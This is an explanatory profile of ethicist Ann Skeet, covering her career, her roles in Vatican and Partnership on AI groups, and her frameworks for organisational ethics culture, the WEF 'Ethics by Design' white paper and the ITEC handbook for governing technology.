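# Ann Skeet: Career, Publications and Views on Ethics in Organisations and AI

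## Who is Ann Skeet, and how did she come to work on ethics?

Ann Skeet runs the leadership ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, where her title is senior director. The Center is an institute of Santa Clara University, the Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. Leadership ethics is the study of the moral duties and dilemmas of people who lead organisations and of those who follow them. Skeet works on corporate culture, the conduct of executives and boards and, increasingly in recent years, how companies govern their use of artificial intelligence. She came to ethics from management. She holds degrees in economics and business, and before joining the Center in 2014 she spent a decade as an executive at the newspaper chain Knight Ridder and eight years running a regional leadership nonprofit.

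People ask Skeet about AI partly because of where she works. Straus (2026), in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?*, interviewed Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and Skeet's co-author on a 2023 handbook. Green said that many people in the technology industry want guidance on problems their training never covered, and that Catholic universities and the Vatican look to Santa Clara because it is in the middle of that industry. Skeet has also been an executive, so she can talk to executives from experience. She told MarketWatch, a financial news site, that "ethics is more important than technology" in an interview for an article on the Church and AI, according to the Center's *Catholic Church's Stance on AI Ethics*. When the National Catholic Reporter sought her advice for Catholic leaders, she said to "remember that you are leading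 people, not technology", which the Center reposted under the headline *In the Age of AI, St. Joseph the Worker Serves as Valuable Symbol*.

The Center also lists many outlets that have carried her views, including Reuters, NPR, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. The list spans her whole public career, and only some of the coverage is about AI. On her blog, *Benison: The Practice of Ethical Leadership*, she comments on current news, and recent subjects include prediction markets and the Canadian prime minister's speech at Davos.

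### The Markkula Center

Santa Clara's president, William Rewak, launched the Center in 1986 with seed money from Mike and Linda Markkula. Mike Markkula, then chair of Apple Computer, feared that American education was producing "ethical agnostics". This history comes from *A University Applied Ethics Center* (Green, DeCosse and colleagues, 2020), written by seven of the Center's people, including Skeet. The founding director, the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, agreed with Markkula that the Center would work on applied ethics across many fields and belong to no single school of the university. By 2020 it had more than twenty-five staff and eleven programme areas. Green and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of staff effort went into work with people and organisations outside the university, including training at Alphabet, Google's parent company. They prefer solving concrete dilemmas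 to debating theory. They also insist that theirs is an ethics centre at a Catholic university, not a "Catholic ethics center", meaning it also draws on secular traditions such as utilitarianism and rights theory.

An institute so focused on the world outside it can clearly use someone who knows how companies and nonprofits run, which helps explain how Skeet, who has no listed degree in philosophy or theology, came to direct one of its programmes.

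### From the telephone company to the Leadership Forum

Skeet earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania, which included a semester at the London School of Economics, and then an MBA at Harvard Business School. Early in her career she worked at C&P Telephone, a Washington-area company now part of Verizon. Her work there was in "outside plant", the cables, poles and other equipment between the exchange and the customer.

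She then spent a decade in newspapers at Knight Ridder, where she rose to vice president of marketing for the San Jose Mercury News and Contra Costa Newspapers in the San Francisco Bay Area. An early Santa Clara University staff page, *Ann Skeet*, lists the vice presidency as her last newspaper job and places her newspaper career before the leadership nonprofit. She was also president of Notre Dame High School San Jose, a Catholic school whose *About Us* page describes its purpose as educating young women for leadership, global citizenship and socially responsible entrepreneurship. The university does not say when she held that post or where it falls in the order of her jobs.

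The nonprofit was American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley, one chapter of a national network that the American Leadership Forum (2022) described as forty years old. Each year the chapter enrols a class of established leaders, deliberately drawn from different sectors, for a year of retreats and discussions with a wilderness trip in the middle. Graduates become Senior Fellows and remain in the network, where they meet in interest groups and call on one another for help. The theory is that people who would otherwise meet only as adversaries, or not at all, will work together on local problems once they have built some trust.

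American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley's *2024.2025 Impact Report* (2025) shows the mix of members in the class that graduated in March 2025. Of the twenty-four, thirteen came from private companies, five from nonprofits, five from government and one from health care. They included the county sheriff, Apple's head of privacy and the director of a centre for day labourers. By their own count, members took part in more than thirty collaborations on matters such as affordable housing, but there is no measure of what these achieved.

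Running the chapter means persuading busy people to give up their time and finding the money to pay for the work. American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley lists its income under individual gifts, tuition, grants from organisations, and fees from a consulting arm that helps nonprofits and public agencies with planning and board development. It had seven staff in 2025 and spent about $2.1 million that year. These figures are from more than a decade after Skeet moved to Santa Clara, so they show the kind of organisation she led but not its size under her. The chief executive has very little authority over the members and relies on being able to bring them together and keep them talking. Much of Skeet's later work with boards and executives calls for the same skill.

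The exact years of her tenure are harder to pin down. In its *2020 Exemplary Leadership Celebration Spotlight*, American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley names Skeet and Chris Block as former chief executives, alongside Suzanne St. John-Crane, who then held the job. When the American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley (2025) announced St. John-Crane's interim successor, it noted that she had been in post for nine years. Skeet's term therefore came before hers, but neither notice gives its first or last year. (The interim successor, as it happens, was David Yarnold, a former executive editor of the Mercury News. The road from that newspaper to the Forum is one that more than one person has taken.)

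Ann Skeet's official biographies list her jobs without explaining why she moved between them, so any account of why she went into ethics is partly guesswork. Her work after the move offers the strongest hint. A later version of Santa Clara University's *Ann Skeet* credits her with launching a programme in social sector ethics, meaning the ethics of nonprofits and charities. She also led the adaptation of *Standards for Excellence*, a national code of ethics and accountability for nonprofits, to fit the Center's own method for making ethical decisions. By then she had long experience of nonprofit boards, having chaired the United Way of Silicon Valley and American Musical Theatre San Jose. The move seems to have been more a continuation of her civic work, with ethics as the explicit subject, than a change of vocation.

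### Her work at the Center

According to the World Economic Forum's short contributor profile, Skeet joined the Center in 2014 as senior director. But Santa Clara University's early staff page calls her "director" and puts her in charge of the Center's work in business ethics, nonprofit ethics and the particular concerns of leaders. The most likely explanation is that the World Economic Forum's profile uses her later title for the whole period. None of these biographies gives the date of her promotion.

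Skeet's move towards AI shows in her biographies from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. A version published with posts from early 2025 lists her interests as corporate culture, corporate governance and ethical leadership, and her teaching as ethics literacy for boards. By mid-2026 the Center had added responsible technology governance to her interests, responsible AI practices in corporations to her research, and technology governance to her teaching. Biographies lag behind the work, and she had already been on AI committees for years, but AI evidently became more central to her job around this time.

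She teaches the board courses at the Leavey Executive Center, the university's school for working executives. Directors appoint and oversee the people who run a company, so they need to know what to ask about a technology that few of them understand in detail. The Center also offers a recorded webinar, listed with her blog posts, on the board's responsibility for ethical culture, meaning the shared habits, incentives and expectations in an organisation that make ethical conduct more or less likely. The pressures it covers include reliance on AI in decision-making, rapid growth and reorganisation.

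Skeet is currently studying how buyers weigh AI risks when one company acquires another. She is working with Tracy Barba, the Center's director of venture ethics, and Vyas Sreenivas of the university's business school. Two philanthropies, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, are funding the research. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *New Study to Examine how Trusted AI Practices Shape Merger and Acquisition Outcomes* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that companies with policies and controls on matters such as privacy, security, fairness and environmental impact get through a buyer's investigation more smoothly and do better when they are acquired. If so, investors would have a financial reason to care about responsible AI, which may well move them faster than an ethical one.

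The study's design may not be able to show whether good AI practices cause better outcomes. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Research Study* describes a five-minute survey and confidential interviews with corporate executives, private equity investors, lawyers and other advisers who work on such deals. These methods can show which AI problems delay or worry buyers, and who inside a company takes responsibility for them. To test for cause, one would want to compare completed deals and account for the likelihood that well-run companies have better AI policies and also sell for more.

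### The Vatican group and other outside posts

In mid-2026 the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics listed three current outside memberships for Skeet. The best known is in the AI Research Group, which works under the Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican department that includes the Centre for Digital Culture. According to Straus, the group dates to about 2018, when Pope Francis asked an Irish bishop, Paul Tighe, to find out who was building AI, who was studying it and where people were thinking seriously about its ethics. The group grew out of Tighe's visits to several American Catholic institutions, including Santa Clara and Notre Dame. Its members are North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists. It is a scholarly collaboration under Vatican auspices, so membership does not make anyone a Vatican official.

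Skeet has played a supporting role in the group's published work. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the group's second book, edited by Scherz and Green (2025), argues that AI can erode people's capacity to choose and act for themselves, for instance through manipulation or the loss of skills. Skeet is not among its two lead authors or eleven contributing authors, but Scherz and Green thank her as one of nine members of the group's education section, who commented on the manuscript at a meeting at the University of Notre Dame in July 2025. Her connection is older than the book. The 2025 version of her biography from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics mentions an academic discussion group on AI involving the Pontifical Council for Culture, which the Vatican later merged into the Dicastery. This was probably the same group or a forerunner of it.

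The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups that develops guidance on responsible AI. Skeet sits on the steering committee of its programme for "enterprise" AI, which deals mainly with organisations that adopt and use AI systems. The Partnership set up the committee in 2025, after two workshops with the software company Salesforce, on the grounds that most existing guidance was for developers and that companies using AI had little guidance of their own. Skeet joined after the eleven founding members.

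The Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI* describes two lines of work. One is a draft framework that companies can use to find and rank the AI risks in their operations, products and supply chains. The other is a set of recommendations on what companies should tell investors about AI. It follows a review of disclosures by fifty of the world's largest companies, which found them patchy and inconsistent. Several committee members work for firms that sell AI or build it into their products, including Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Salesforce. This gives the committee practical knowledge, but it also means that Skeet is helping to write standards alongside people from some of the companies those standards would cover. The Partnership on AI does not say what each member contributed.

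Her third post is on the advisory board of the Center for Technology and Human Dignity at Benedictine College, a Catholic college in Atchison, Kansas. The college announced the centre in September 2025, and OSV News' *Benedictine College in Kansas creates new center to address AI* (2025) reported that it would host talks and discussions. Benedictine College's *Promoting Catholic Digital and Biomedical Ethics* describes the centre's mission as applying Church teaching to new digital and biomedical technologies. Benedictine College's *Board of Advisors* lists Skeet, Green, Paul Scherz and John Slattery, who all belong to the Vatican group, as does the centre's director, Mariele Courtois. The Vatican and Benedictine posts are therefore best read as evidence of Skeet's standing within a single, fairly small circle of Catholic scholars of technology, and the Partnership on AI post as evidence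 of her separate standing among companies and policy groups.

Older biographies also mention posts that have since ended. Skeet served on the World Economic Forum's steering committee for the responsible use of technology, where she co-wrote a paper on designing ethics into organisations. She also belonged to an earlier Partnership on AI working group on labour and the economy, where she co-wrote a framework for workers' well-being. Santa Clara University once listed the working group as a current membership, but the Center now describes both roles in the past tense. She has also completed a two-year term on the ethical standards committee of the Standards for Excellence Institute, the nonprofit whose code she adapted.

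## How does she think organisations can make ethics routine?

Skeet thinks that how people behave at work depends heavily on the pressures, habits and rewards around them, as well as their character. An honest engineer with an impossible deadline and a boss who punishes bad news may approve a product she would object to elsewhere. If Skeet is right, firing someone after a scandal leaves much of the cause in place. She told the podcast host Craig Dowden that organisations should examine the whole system before they blame one "bad apple", according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ethical Leadership in Complex Times*. She still holds individuals responsible, and in the same conversation called ethics "both an individual and a team sport".

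### Her own tools

In April 2017, in *Practice of Ethical Leadership*, Skeet set out six things that ethical leaders do. The first is to show good character, because staff judge everything a leader does by what they think of her as a person. The other five are actions:

- creating community, by basing decisions on a shared mission and values
- encouraging ethical conduct, and watching for the conditions in which people reason badly, such as hurry, tiredness and fear
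- staying disciplined in their role, which means knowing whose interests they are there to represent
- clarifying culture when something goes wrong, by admitting the gap between stated and actual values
- designing ethical systems, so that pay and promotion follow the mission

Skeet suggests judging leaders by how well they use these five actions. After a safety failure, for instance, a company could ask whether the manager had set too fast a pace, whether she owned up to the problem, and whether she then changed what the bonus scheme rewarded.

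In her October 2019 article, *Defining Healthy Organizational Culture*, Skeet turns from the leader to the whole organisation. She borrows the psychiatrist Daniel Siegel's description of mental health as integration, the linking of parts that remain distinct. By analogy, a healthy organisation has empathetic relationships, departments that work together, and a habit of examining itself. For relationships, she recommends that companies nurture empathy, build community deliberately and tell stories about good conduct. To connect departments, they should adopt one framework for ethical decisions, link separate divisions and keep returning to the mission. For self-examination, they should remember their history, assess themselves regularly and admit uncertainty. In practice, a company might rotate promising managers between an old division and a new one, or have them experience its service as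 a customer does. The goal is what Skeet calls "ethical organizational reflexivity", where people act ethically almost automatically because they share expectations about good conduct.

Skeet uses the comparison with the brain to organise her advice, but it isn't evidence about companies. She has stronger evidence from a study of companies' experiences of managing culture, which she published with Cecilia Martinez and Pedro Sasia in the journal *Business Horizons* in 2020. According to the abstract in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Other Resources*, they found consistent patterns in the conditions, cultural elements and opportunities that help ethics spread. Skeet explains the cultural elements in *Ethics by Design*, a 2021 guide for executives. They can be declared, such as slogans; structural, such as pay grades; symbolic, such as who gets which office; or normative, meaning what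 people believe or treat as taboo. She writes that companies that rely on one or two kinds are less likely to use ethics effectively, and that several in Silicon Valley have relied too heavily on catchy phrases.

Her third tool, described in *Culture Self-Assessment Practice Process Design* (2019), is a process for assessing a company's culture. Skeet designed it for boards because, under US federal sentencing guidelines, an effective compliance programme should promote a culture of ethical conduct. The process has ten steps. First, the company agrees on the audience, purpose and scope, chooses its data sources and software, picks senior managers to interview and drafts a design. Interviews of about an hour with those managers then shape the questions for half-day focus groups. In the focus groups, employees answer anonymously on a device, usually on a scale with room for comments, and the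 group sees the results at once. The facilitator asks more about questions where the answers vary widely or fall into distinct groups. An outside assessor analyses the results and presents them to the board, senior management or both, and the company's leaders decide what to change.

Seagate Technology, which makes data storage devices, piloted the materials, according to *What Are These Materials?* from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Companies can hire any assessor, and the Center charges a fee if it does the job itself. Skeet wants to make culture management a "hard skill" that companies can measure, as she put it in a press release from the Center. Anonymity should help, because people are more candid when their boss can't trace their answers. But her term for the results, "objective data", is generous, because focus groups record what employees think of the culture. To learn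 how people behave, a company would need to compare those opinions with complaints, investigations and actual decisions.

### "Ethics by Design"

The following year, Skeet took these ideas into a joint project with the consulting firm Deloitte and the Markkula Center. The result was the World Economic Forum's *Ethics by Design* (2020), a white paper on how companies can organise themselves to use technology responsibly. The team interviewed executives at 13 companies in late summer 2020. Seven of the companies were in the Fortune 500, the list of the largest US companies by revenue, and the executives worked in seven countries. Skeet's guide adds two nonprofits to the count. The white paper combines the interviews with published company examples and earlier psychology research. It describes no survey by the team, although the Saudi Gazette's *Ethics by Design* (2020), a news story on the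 launch, also mentioned surveys.

Skeet was one of seven "lead contributors" and the only one from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Four others came from Deloitte, including one on leave at Stanford, and two worked at the World Economic Forum, including one on secondment from Salesforce. Her Center profile calls her a co-author, while the Center's *Collaboration with the World Economic Forum and Deloitte Encourages Ethical Use* calls her a "major/significant contributor". Nobody has published a breakdown of who wrote what. Her influence is clearest in the section on motivation, which follows the three capacities in her 2019 article.

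The central theory comes from *Treating Ethics as a Design Problem* (2017), by the behavioural scientists Epley and Tannenbaum. They dispute three common beliefs: that ethics is a property of people and not of their surroundings, that good intentions lead to good actions, and that people reason first and act afterwards. They argue that policies work better when they are designed around attention, construal (how people interpret a situation) and motivation. The World Economic Forum uses these as its three design principles.

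*Attention* is about whether people notice an ethical question. In one experiment, half the people counting basketball passes in a video missed a person in a gorilla suit walking across the court. Well-timed reminders can help. New Mexico cut overpayments of unemployment benefit by 35 percent with a pop-up message that reminded claimants to report their earnings accurately. Companies can use checklists or hold "pre-mortems", meetings at the start of a project where people imagine how it could go wrong.

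*Construal* is how people interpret their situation. Students cooperated less in a resource-sharing game when researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" than when they called it the "Community Game". A company can prompt staff to ask "is it right?" as well as "is it legal?", and can bring in people its product will affect.

*Motivation* makes people act on what they have seen. The argument is that most people want to behave well, and that cash incentives can displace that wish. When the British tax agency wrote to late payers that they were among the few in their town who hadn't paid, compliance rose by 6.8 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for letters that didn't mention the town. Tools for companies include job rotation, public recognition and ethics boards with real power.

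The interviewers found that companies struggled most with construal. Many had good ways to flag an issue but poor ways to decide what to do about it. Some had invested heavily in decision frameworks that staff couldn't easily use.

The white paper's fullest example is Microsoft, which released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations with the public, in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours after pranksters taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks. The company then set up an ethics committee and an Office of Responsible AI, appointed "Champs" across its offices to advise colleagues and pass concerns upwards, and began requiring impact assessments during product development. A senior leader told the interviewers about an assessment of software that could imitate any human voice. The team interviewed voice actors, controlled how the technology could be used and limited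 how far customers could customise it. This is the white paper's most persuasive example because the process changed a product, although the account comes from Microsoft itself.

The white paper ends with ten recommendations:

1. Invest in attention, construal and motivation together.
2. Assess whether staff act from the company's values or mainly to stay out of trouble.
3. Examine the organisation regularly.
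4. Check for a sense of responsibility to society, a climate of trust and good habits of deliberation.
5. Involve the people a decision affects, consider later consequences and explain the reasons publicly.
6. Write a guide for ethical decisions that fits the mission.
7. Train any central ethics committee to use it.
8. Treat difficult moments as chances to introduce ethics.
9. Record what the company learned from them.
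10. Build ethics into hiring, orientation, training and evaluation.

Skeet, Ammanath and Lim condensed the work into an article for the Forum's website, *5 traits of organizations that use tech responsibly*. The five traits are technical knowledge, social responsibility, a foundation of trust, ethical deliberation and leadership commitment. The middle three are the conditions in the fourth recommendation, and Skeet had already identified them in her research with Martinez and Sasia. Skeet, Ammanath and Lim also write that companies with these traits are building stronger businesses, but 13 interviews are not enough to establish this.

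### A hiring tool with a deadline

A team might test an AI tool it has built to rank job applicants and find on Wednesday that it shortlists 30 percent of the men but only 18 percent of equally qualified women. Its biggest customer wants the tool on Friday. In many companies, an engineer would mention the result in a long message thread, and a manager would log it as a bug to fix in the next version.

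To direct attention, the company could make the test a required step before release, so that whoever has to sign off sees the result. One company in the World Economic Forum's examples put its human rights assessment into the sales approval process because raising the issue at any other point would have had little effect.

Depending on how it construes the gap, the team may see a bug or a group of women losing a fair chance at a job. Including recruiters and applicants in the discussion would make the second view harder to avoid. The team would still have to decide whether to delay the launch, restrict the tool or retrain it, so the company needs to agree on a rule in advance, such as never giving customers a tool with an unexplained gap of this size.

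Even a team that accepts all this may ship on Friday if its bonus depends on the date. Someone therefore needs the authority to stop the release, and the team must not lose its bonus for the delay. The white paper quotes a Boeing engineer who filed a formal complaint about the 737 MAX, the airliner involved in two fatal crashes. The engineer was "willing to stand up for safety and quality" but could not affect either. Similarly, the first version of IBM's AI ethics board raised awareness but had too little power to make decisions, so the company restructured it. Changes to authority and bonuses are probably the hardest part to copy, and the Forum concedes in a note that a company's financial obligations may limit what any one executive can do.

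### Workers who live with AI

While the white paper is mostly for people who build or buy technology, Skeet also worked on guidance about the employees on the receiving end. In August 2020 the Partnership on AI published its *Framework for Promoting Workforce Well-being in the AI-Integrated Workplace*, which divides well-being into six "pillars":

| Pillar | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Privacy, free expression, freedom from discrimination |
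| Physical | Safety, health, balance between work and life |
| Financial | Job security, fair pay, equal opportunity |
| Intellectual | Quality of work, skills, meaningful tasks |
| Emotional | Community, inclusion, autonomy |
| Purpose and meaning | Dignity, technology that serves people |

Employers also get four tools: points to consider before starting, recommendations, discussion questions and a survey of workers. Under the physical pillar, for example, AI might detect signs of strain and remind a worker to take a break. But it might also push them into longer hours, especially if their pay depends on its ratings.

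Skeet's profile lists her as a co-author of this document too, but the document names no authors. An expert group produced it, and the Partnership thanks Skeet and four others by name for their input. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *All in the Service of Humanity*, she led the Center's side of the collaboration.

The Partnership on AI warns that workers may not know an AI system is "nudging" them, and asks who decides which behaviour counts as good. This is also a problem for "Ethics by Design", because the same question applies to a company that nudges its staff towards ethics. An open reminder before a product release seems harmless, but covert steering would be hard to reconcile with Skeet's emphasis on employees' moral autonomy.

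### Does it change conduct?

The white paper gathered practices and executives' accounts of them but did not measure outcomes. The World Economic Forum still says it "confirmed" its hypothesis that companies get more lasting ethical results when they combine all three principles. Its support is a handful of well-known failures and the examples that executives chose to describe. It did not compare these companies with similar ones that did less, and the executives had every reason to present their programmes well. The Forum's web page also calls the recommended steps "proven to be more effective" than conventional approaches such as compliance training. There are real experiments behind that claim, but they mostly measure how one small change affects one countable action, such as paying a tax bill, which is unlike deciding whether to release a hiring tool.

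In *Making Behavioral Ethics Research More Useful for Ethics Management Practice*, Maesschalck (2021) makes a related criticism of the whole field. He argues that researchers simplify situations so much that managers can do little with the findings, and that turning the findings into simple recommendations may do harm. He wants researchers to develop proposals and test them in working organisations, a step missing here.

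Broader research gives Skeet's starting point some support. *Do ethics matter?*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), examines how closely 28 ethical factors are linked to voluntary helpful behaviour at work. The correlation was 0.57 for ethical culture and only 0.11 for moral identity, a general personal trait. But it was 0.60 for employees' own skill at moral practice, so individuals also matter a good deal, at least in what they have learned to do. These correlations concern helpfulness, which is different from refusing to do wrong, and they can't show that changing a culture will change conduct. *Ethical Behavior in Organizations* likewise recommends studying personal values and ethical climate together. Skeet's 2017 model, which puts character first, fits this evidence better than the white paper's stronger language about surroundings.

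According to *A Paradox of Ethics*, an organisation's ethics become harder to protect as they improve, partly because the people who set the standards keep adding new responsibilities. That would be a reason to follow the Center's advice to repeat the self-assessment, even after a good result.

Skeet's guide discusses "ethics washing", talk of ethics that changes nothing, in connection with misleading claims to investors about environmental and social performance. She recommends outside help with setting and tracking goals, stock indices based on environmental and social measures, and a public statement of whose interests the company considers. These might expose a false claim, but they would do little to make a company listen to an ethics office it ignores.

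She gives a better answer in her work on culture, where she argues that organisations need to back their words with structure, rewards and authority. The World Economic Forum agrees that publishing principles guarantees nothing, and warns that checklists can become "tick boxes". *‘You can give them wings to fly’*, a paper on health care management, cites earlier findings that mission statements have no effect when leaders don't live by them, and can make staff cynical.

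Some of the white paper's examples fall short of this standard. It praises the software company DataRobot for tracking how often the media mention it in connection with ethics, which measures publicity. It also cites Amazon's refusal to sell facial recognition to police as a sign of ethics at work, although it says elsewhere that Amazon acted after a public outcry. Projects that companies turn down are still good evidence, since refusing a sale costs money.

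The culture self-assessment is the strongest check Skeet offers, because employees can say anonymously that the company doesn't follow its stated values. But her ten steps end with a presentation to the company's leaders. None of the steps requires the company to publish the results, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had acted on them.

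## What did she write with Brian Patrick Green and José Roger Flahaux?

In June 2023, Skeet, Green and Flahaux published *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies*, a handbook for companies that make or use new technology. It includes Skeet's tools for improving a company's culture and lays out a five-stage process for turning broad principles, such as respect for privacy, into rules that staff can follow and managers can check (Flahaux, Green and Skeet, 2023). It is known as the ITEC handbook, after the Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture, an initiative that the Markkula Center runs with the support of the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture.

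José Roger Flahaux is a retired technology executive who worked in operations and supply chains at companies including SanDisk and Corsair Components. He trained as an electrical engineer in Belgium and has taught engineering management at San José State University. Brian Patrick Green, the Center's director of technology ethics, earned a degree in genetics before his doctorate in ethics and social theory, and he teaches AI ethics in Santa Clara's graduate school of engineering. Both biographies appear on the web page for *The ITEC Handbook*, which Flahaux and Green wrote with Skeet.

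No chapter is credited to an individual author, so who contributed what can only be inferred. Skeet's contribution is the easiest to identify, because the handbook recommends her ten-step culture self-assessment, her six practices of ethical leadership, and the four kinds of cultural element from her research with Martinez and Sasia. Green co-wrote the Center's *Ethics in Technology Practice*, a set of teaching materials and design tools that the handbook offers to product teams. The performance targets, monthly reviews and named owner for every task look like the work of someone who has run operations, which suggests that Flahaux contributed them.

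### What the Vatican contributed

Bishop Paul Tighe, whose visits to Santa Clara and other universities led to the Vatican's AI Research Group, gives a similar account of the handbook's origin in its foreword, "A Word from Rome". He writes that it came out of meetings between the Vatican and the technology world. Senior people in Silicon Valley had impressed him with their wish to keep high ethical standards, and he found that very different companies agreed on values such as fairness, safety and privacy. He hoped the handbook would help well-intentioned executives build those values into how their companies work.

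The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics (2023) announced ITEC and the handbook together on 28 June 2023, "with support from and collaboration with the Vatican", but did not describe that support in more detail. Tighe, then secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, described a collaboration between the Center, professionals from Bay Area companies and the Centre for Digital Culture. ITEC is part of the Markkula Center, which published the handbook with the university.

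Pope Francis did not write the handbook, and Tighe's foreword mentions him only for his fondness for the word "encounters". The Catholic News Agency headline, *Keep humanity the focus of tech innovations, says new Vatican-approved ethics guide*, implies a formal approval that neither the foreword nor the Center's announcement mentions.

Tighe stresses that the handbook respects the different beliefs of people who work in technology, and most of its arguments are about trust, reputation and long-term shareholder value. But Catholic thought shows in places. One of the handbook's principles is "subsidiarity", the idea that the people closest to a decision's effects should make it where possible. In his preface to Scherz and Green, Tighe lists subsidiarity among the principles of Catholic social teaching.

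### Who should read it

Skeet, Green and Flahaux wrote the handbook for five groups: chief executives and their senior colleagues, company lawyers, human resources managers, the managers who develop and support products, and a "technology ethics champion", the executive who leads the whole effort. Few people will read it from beginning to end, so a chart shows each group which parts it needs. The handbook is also meant for companies that buy technology instead of building it. For example, a retailer that targets advertising with purchased location data has ethical decisions to make even if it employs no AI engineers.

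Skeet told the broadcaster Voice of America that she and her co-authors had "tried to write in the language of business and engineers" so that readers would recognise some of the checklists. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *New Handbook Highlights Ways to Develop Tech Ethically*, she also wanted to help executives out of the "analysis paralysis" of waiting to see how governments would regulate AI.

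They mostly succeeded with the first aim. A manager who has worked with project plans and quarterly targets will find the format familiar. But the format brings a good deal of jargon, including a "Responsible Technology Mindset and Culture Management System", and an engineer may have to read many pages before finding practical steps to take.

### From a principle to an encryption rule

The principles come in four layers, which Flahaux, Green and Skeet (2023), in *ITEC Principles and How to Use Them*, also published separately:

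- One *anchoring* principle gives the purpose of the rest: "Our actions are for the common good of humanity and the environment".
- Seven *guiding* principles cover dignity and rights, well-being, investment in humanity, justice and inclusion, the Earth, accountability, and transparency.
- Forty-six *specifying* principles spell out the guiding ones. Under accountability, for example, organisations should tell the people concerned about serious risks.
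- *Action* principles tell people what to do in a particular situation. Each company writes its own, with some samples to start from.

Respect for human dignity and rights shows how the layers connect. One of its specifying principles is privacy and confidentiality, which requires technology to protect personal data. That is still too general for an engineer to apply to a database. Flahaux and colleagues suggest that the care a company takes with data should match the harm the data could cause. They then draft a rule requiring end-to-end encryption, which scrambles data so that only the sender and recipient can read it, at a strength that depends on how sensitive the data is. They leave the strength and the data classification system blank because both depend on the product.

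Suppose a firm makes an app for booking medical appointments. It might put a patient's reason for the visit in its most sensitive class of data and the clinic's opening hours in its least sensitive. It would then specify an encryption standard for the most sensitive class. The firm would add this rule to the product's requirements document before design began, and the quality department would test for it as it tests for speed and reliability. The team would also record its ethical and technical decisions for later assessments. A second action principle, to collect no more data than necessary, might lead the team to drop the question about the reason for the visit.

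Some of the sample action principles are for managers. One commits a company not to develop products faster than it can consider their ethical effects, which might mean slowing a profitable launch. Another deals with products that have addictive qualities. Such a product might suggest that the user take a break, or it might become "boring" after a while.

Flahaux and colleagues acknowledge that rules have limits. The more specific a company's principles are, the more of them it needs, and a list that covered every case would never end. Principles also conflict, as privacy and safety often do, and none is absolute. They compare these limits to those of the law, which needs judges and juries as well as statutes.

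For hard cases, they recommend the Markkula Center's framework for ethical decisions. People identify the issue, gather the facts and look at the options through six "lenses": rights, justice, overall consequences, the common good, virtue and care for relationships. They then choose an option, ask what someone they respect would say about it, act, and review how it turned out. This is a sensible way to avoid missing something important. It won't settle a dispute between people who agree on the facts but weigh privacy and safety differently, so somebody still needs the authority to decide.

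### The five stages

Most of the handbook is about building the principles into a company. *An Overview of the Five Stages of the ITEC Roadmap* (Flahaux, Green and Skeet, 2023) gives a shorter version. The fourth stage has two parts with different leaders.

| Stage | Who leads | What the company does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commitment | Chief executive or ethics champion | Briefs the board, weighs the risks of doing nothing, decides whether to go ahead | An anchoring principle, a public policy statement and an appointed champion |
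| 2. Assessment | Ethics champion | Surveys and interviews staff, checks how products get made | Two reports, on culture and on product processes |
| 3. Governance framework | Ethics champion | Sets principles, responsibilities and measures | A framework for the board to approve |
| 4a. Culture | Head of human resources | Plans training, changes job descriptions and performance reviews | A working system for managing culture |
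| 4b. Products | Head of product development | Finds out what affected people need, adds ethical requirements to each step from design to customer support | A working system for managing products |
| 5. Operation and improvement | Ethics champion or chief operating officer | Reviews results and corrects problems | Annual plans with targets, and annual reports |

Each stage ends with a checklist that gives every item an owner and a target date. In stage 1, for example, someone has to confirm that board members have a basic knowledge of technology ethics. The champion should report to both the chief executive and a board committee, which makes it harder for one executive to hide bad news.

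The product half of stage 4 covers customers' behaviour as well as the company's. A firm should tell users which uses are harmful, watch for violations and decide what happens to people who break the rules. Flahaux and colleagues also suggest AI tools to detect misuse as it happens. These tools could protect other people, but they could also mean watching everyone who uses the product, so the privacy principle ought to limit how far a company goes.

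In stage 5, managers review results every month, senior executives every quarter and the board once a year. Each company should tell its employees the results of the annual assessment and include its progress in a public report on environmental, social and governance matters. This is more open than Skeet's earlier self-assessment, which could end with a private presentation to the company's leaders. However, the company writes the report itself, and no outsider has to check it.

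The annual checklist also mixes substance with reputation. One item is whether results are improving in line with the company's targets. Others are whether it has carried out its public relations plan and whether competitors and analysts recognise its focus on responsible technology. A company could do well on those last two without making a safer product. The appendix on performance is more demanding because it requires companies to measure their effects on people and the environment as well as the work they have done.

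### What about companies that don't want it?

A voluntary roadmap may help only leaders who already want one. ITEC cannot compel companies, and Flahaux and colleagues say they don't aim to mandate their principles. They accept much of this objection. They put the decision to commit first, warn that half-hearted efforts can upset both staff and customers, and admit that a new leader with no interest in ethics puts the whole culture at serious risk.

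They mainly reply that bad intentions are rarer than people think. In their view, most leaders mean well but overlook people their products affect, lack the skills or resources, assess risks inconsistently, or slip back into old habits. A detailed plan could help with all of these problems. They add that a company need not start at the top. Employees often begin in the middle of the roadmap, for instance by changing how their own team designs products, and the company fills in the earlier stages later.

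They appeal to the self-interest of less well-meaning leaders, arguing that scandals drive away customers and good employees and that shareholders need the public to trust the company. *Bridging the Gap between the Theory of Ethical Principles and the Practice* also warns that industry leaders who don't soon adopt an ethical framework will find themselves in a "quagmire" of contradictory laws.

The reply about good intentions is persuasive for a company that wants to do better but doesn't know how. The appeal to self-interest works only when the company pays for the harm it causes. If the harm falls on strangers, or comes to light after the executives have left, the ethical choice may simply cost money. Flahaux and colleagues acknowledge that most company law still requires directors to put shareholder value first. The warning about regulation is weaker still, because one firm's ethics programme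 won't stop two governments from passing conflicting laws.

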